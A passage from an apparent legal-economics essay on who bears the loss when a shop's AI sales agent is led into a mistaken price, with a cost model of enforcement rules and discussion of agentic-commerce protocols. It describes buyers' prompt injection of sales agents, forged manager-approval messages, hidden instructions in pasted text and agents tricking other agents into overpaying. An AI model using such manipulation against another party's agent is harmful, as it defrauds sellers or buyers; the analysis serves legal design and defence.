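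Kronman also explains why the law often lets people profit from what they know. He distinguishes information that people acquire deliberately, by spending money or effort, from information they come across by chance. A mining company would stop paying for surveys if it had to tell every landowner what they showed before making an offer. The British customer might claim the same protection for the hour he spent on the shop's chatbot, but a survey finds ore that people can use, while his hour produced only a way to pay the shop less. Even if he exposed a weakness that the shop can now fix, he could have reported it without demanding £8,000 of goods for a fifth of the price, and a shop that wants such reports can offer a reward.

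In *Mutual And Unilateral Mistake in Contract Law*, Rasmusen and Ayres (1993) use an economic model to suggest that courts should release a mistaken party only if the goods went to somebody who values them less than the seller does. If the buyer would have paid £900 for the machine, the mistake changed only the price, and on this test the owner is bound. However, Rasmusen and Ayres assumed that the mistakes that hurt sellers "are not caused by the buyer", so that enforcing the contracts would not produce more mistakes. That assumption is false for prompt injection, where the buyer causes the mistake.

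Rasmusen and Ayres's second model supports the owner. In it, the parties can pay for information that affects the price but not whether they should trade, and the model treats that spending as waste. When such information is cheap, the best rule in the model is to release the mistaken party, because under that rule nobody has a reason to collect it.

### Who could have prevented the error?

Who could more easily have prevented the loss depends on what went wrong. If the owner told her agent to clear the stock and set no minimum price, she could have prevented the loss by adding one sentence to her instructions. If a bug drops a digit from the price, only the shop or its supplier could have found the fault beforehand. An agent that invents a discount unprompted falls somewhere between bad instructions and a software malfunction, but again only the shop's side could have tested for it. An honest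 buyer has a good claim to his bargain in all of these cases, at least if the price gave him no reason for suspicion. If the buyer induced the error, he could have prevented the loss most easily, by not doing so.

A legal rule affects both sides' behaviour, which makes it difficult to decide who should bear the loss. Rasmusen points out that if an agent's mistakes never affect a contract, the people who deal with agents have no reason to be careful, and that if mistakes always cancel it, employers have no reason to be careful. Splitting the loss gives each side too little reason to be careful. One solution is to make the result depend on how each side behaved.

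### A small model

Suppose a shop's AI sales agent sometimes agrees to sell a machine for £200, £700 below the owner's minimum price. Each month, ten buyers would try to manipulate the agent if they expected to profit, and four honest buyers ask questions that might trigger the same error. Without precautions, the error occurs in half of these conversations. If the owner spends £200 a month on tests and price checks, it occurs in one in ten.

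An attempt costs a manipulator £50 in time and software. He doesn't want the machine himself, and reselling it costs him £100, so a successful attempt brings in £600. An honest buyer wants to use the machine, and if the shop cancels his order, he has wasted £150 on hiring a van and clearing a space.

The £700 is not a cost to society, because the buyer gains what the shop loses. The social cost is what the owner spends on precautions (x), plus what manipulators spend on attempts (e), plus whatever people waste on resales and cancelled orders. Three rules give different results:

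- **Always enforce.** Without precautions, the owner would expect seven mistaken sales a month and lose £4,900. With them she expects 1.4 and loses £980, so she spends the £200. A manipulator still has a one-in-ten chance of gaining £600, which is worth £60 to him and costs £50, so all ten try.
- **Never enforce.** The owner can cancel every mistaken sale and spends nothing on precautions. Manipulators have nothing to gain, so they don't try. But two honest buyers a month lose £150 each.
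- **Enforce only for buyers who neither knew of nor caused the error.** Manipulators again have nothing to gain. The owner must honour her mistaken sales to honest buyers, which would cost her £1,400 a month without precautions and £280 with them, so she spends the £200.

| Rule | Precautions (x) | Attempts (e) | Waste | Social cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always enforce | £200 | £500 | £100 | £800 |
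| Never enforce | £0 | £0 | £300 | £300 |
| Enforce only for innocent buyers | £200 | £0 | £0 | £200 |

Always enforcing could also lead the owner to spend too much on preventing errors. Suppose she could pay someone £900 a month to review every sale, which would cut the error rate to 1%. Manipulators would give up, and her own expected costs would fall from £1,180 to £928, so she would hire the reviewer. But the social cost would rise to £900. She would be spending an extra £700 to prevent £600 of waste, because she also wants to avoid transfers that cost society nothing. Under the third rule, she would not hire the reviewer.

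The third rule costs only £100 a month less than the second, and the model assumes that courts can identify manipulators perfectly and for free. One £1,200 dispute a year would eliminate that advantage. If each cancelled order wasted £90 instead of £150, never enforcing would be cheaper. The £200 spent on precautions under the third rule has no social benefit in this model, because it only prevents transfers to honest buyers.

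On the other hand, the model makes the second rule look better than it is by assuming that the shop cancels only real mistakes. A shop that could cancel any sale by calling the price an error would be tempted to do so whenever it regretted a genuine discount. Its customers would soon stop trusting its prices, and the model leaves out that harm.

### When software does the probing

If an attempt costs £50, shops could make manipulation unprofitable by detecting and cancelling just over one in six of the successful attempts, because the expected gain would fall below £50. But if software can make an attempt for £1, shops would have to catch more than 59 in 60. A manipulator who is caught under the third rule gets his money back, so at £1 an attempt he risks very little, and cancelling the sale would not be enough to deter him. The shop would need damages for the cost of dealing with him, or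 a price floor in its checkout.

Always enforcing mistaken prices would be the worst rule in a market where software bargains for buyers and sellers. Buyers' agents could try thousands of phrasings, share whichever worked and buy a shop's entire stock before the owner noticed. Small shops that couldn't afford good defences would probably stop letting software bargain, and honest hagglers would lose their discounts too. But if courts never enforced a mistaken price, buyers' agents could not rely on a surprisingly good quote. To protect themselves, they might order the same machine from three shops and cancel two of the orders.

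The third rule works at scale only if a buyer is responsible for his agent's messages, whether or not he has read them, as Ayres and Balkin's approach implies. The same should apply to sellers. If a shop's agent probes a buyer's agent and tricks it into paying £2,000 for the machine, the shop has no better claim to the extra money than the forger has to his discount.

### Buyers who did nothing wrong

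A rule that depends on manipulation gives shops a reason to allege it. The owner who regrets a £200 sale has £700 at stake and also holds the chat log. Some innocent conversations look suspicious. A customer who writes "ignore that last price, what's the best you can do?" can sound like someone attempting prompt injection. Another may ask the same thing for an hour because his English is poor. A third may paste a product description from a website into the chat without noticing that it contains hidden instructions. A filter that searches for known tricks could flag all three.

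Ayres and Balkin's essay suggests a way to protect these people. They explain that liability sometimes depends on what a person actually thought because a stricter rule would deter others from lawful conduct. Their examples concern free speech and include a recent case in which the US Supreme Court required prosecutors to show that a man accused of making online threats had some understanding of their effect. Haggling matters less than free speech, but shoppers who could lose a purchase because of a clumsy sentence will also be more cautious. Software does not feel this fear, so the reason does not extend to messages that a buyer's software agent writes.

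A court could therefore require the shop to prove what a human buyer knew or intended, but judge an agent's messages by how a reasonable reader would understand them. The buyer who slept while his agent forged an approval would then lose the machine without the court having to find that he lied. The shop should also have to identify the message it objects to, which is easy when a message falsely states that the manager has approved £200. A general complaint that the customer was manipulative should not be enough, because it would cover almost anyone who bargains well.

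It would also help to reduce what a seller can save by wrongly accusing an honest buyer. Germany's rule makes a seller who cancels pay for what an honest buyer wasted. Under that rule, the owner in the model would still pay for precautions, and she would save only £150 by wrongly accusing an honest buyer, instead of £700. The social cost would be £260, which is £60 more than under the third rule. The weaker incentive to accuse honest buyers may be worth the extra £60 if courts often find it hard to tell them from manipulators.

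### Tort law, or rules made in advance

Lingwall and Hyde (2025), in *Pure Imagination*, would take some of these disputes out of contract law. They propose measuring a bargain's "contractual distance", which concerns the extent to which the parties reached a rational agreement, and its "contractual entropy", which is how uncertain the law and the facts are. They think tort law may work better where both are high. A £200 settlement that two agents reach because of a forged approval would probably be such a case.

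The main practical effect would be on the remedy. As with Jake Moffatt's claim against Air Canada, the honest buyer in the model could recover only his loss of £150, and in many places a court could reduce that if he had been careless himself. This is close to the result under German law.

But the law of negligence often restricts claims for purely financial loss, so he might get nothing. A supplier also needs to know whether it has a contract before it sends the goods, and neither party would know until a court had decided how much distance and entropy was too much.

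David Hoffman and Bridget McCormack, who wrote the white paper *Agentic Commerce Needs Legal Infrastructure, and The Courts Are Coming*, want businesses to settle such questions before disputes arise. According to the AAA-ICDR, which McCormack heads, they doubt that the market will produce the necessary rules by itself. Hoffman gives examples of what could go wrong. After two agents negotiate, lawyers might find published terms, negotiated changes, the agents' logs and the platform's settings, with no agreement about which of these is the contract. Or one failed purchase could lead to claims against everyone from the supplier to the model's developer and the payment company. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026) reports that they also worry about class actions over an error that software has repeated in thousands or even millions of transactions.

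The American Arbitration Association and the company Integra Ledger have begun to build part of this infrastructure. The Paypers' *AAA and Integra Ledger launch agentic commerce legal protocol* reports that their Legal Context Protocol is meant to give deals between agents verifiable terms, a legal jurisdiction and a way to resolve disputes. The Association's *The Missing Layer in AI-Driven Commerce* summarises a related framework for establishing who is behind an action, whom they are acting for, what the parties agreed, and what authority each agent had.

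The question about authority is the most useful one for the machine's owner. If the buyer's agent could have looked up her 10% limit, an honest buyer would have known that £200 was a mistake, and a forger could not have claimed to be an honest buyer. A shop that haggles won't want to publish its lowest price, but it could let buyers' agents check whether a particular quote is authorised without revealing the limit.

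Businesses can usually replace an unsuitable legal rule with a better one in their contract, but Rasmusen pointed out that here the unreliable agent would be negotiating the replacement. Agreeing on the rules before switching the agents on also avoids this problem.

But whoever writes the rules may favour themselves. The AAA earns its income from resolving disputes, so it has an interest in more of them going to arbitration. FBT Gibbons' *AI Agents Are Starting to Act Inside the Transaction* predicts that everyone involved in a failed purchase will try to pass on the loss, and suggests that card networks and payment processors may shape the market before courts or regulators do. A shopper who buys one machine is unlikely to have any say in what those companies decide.
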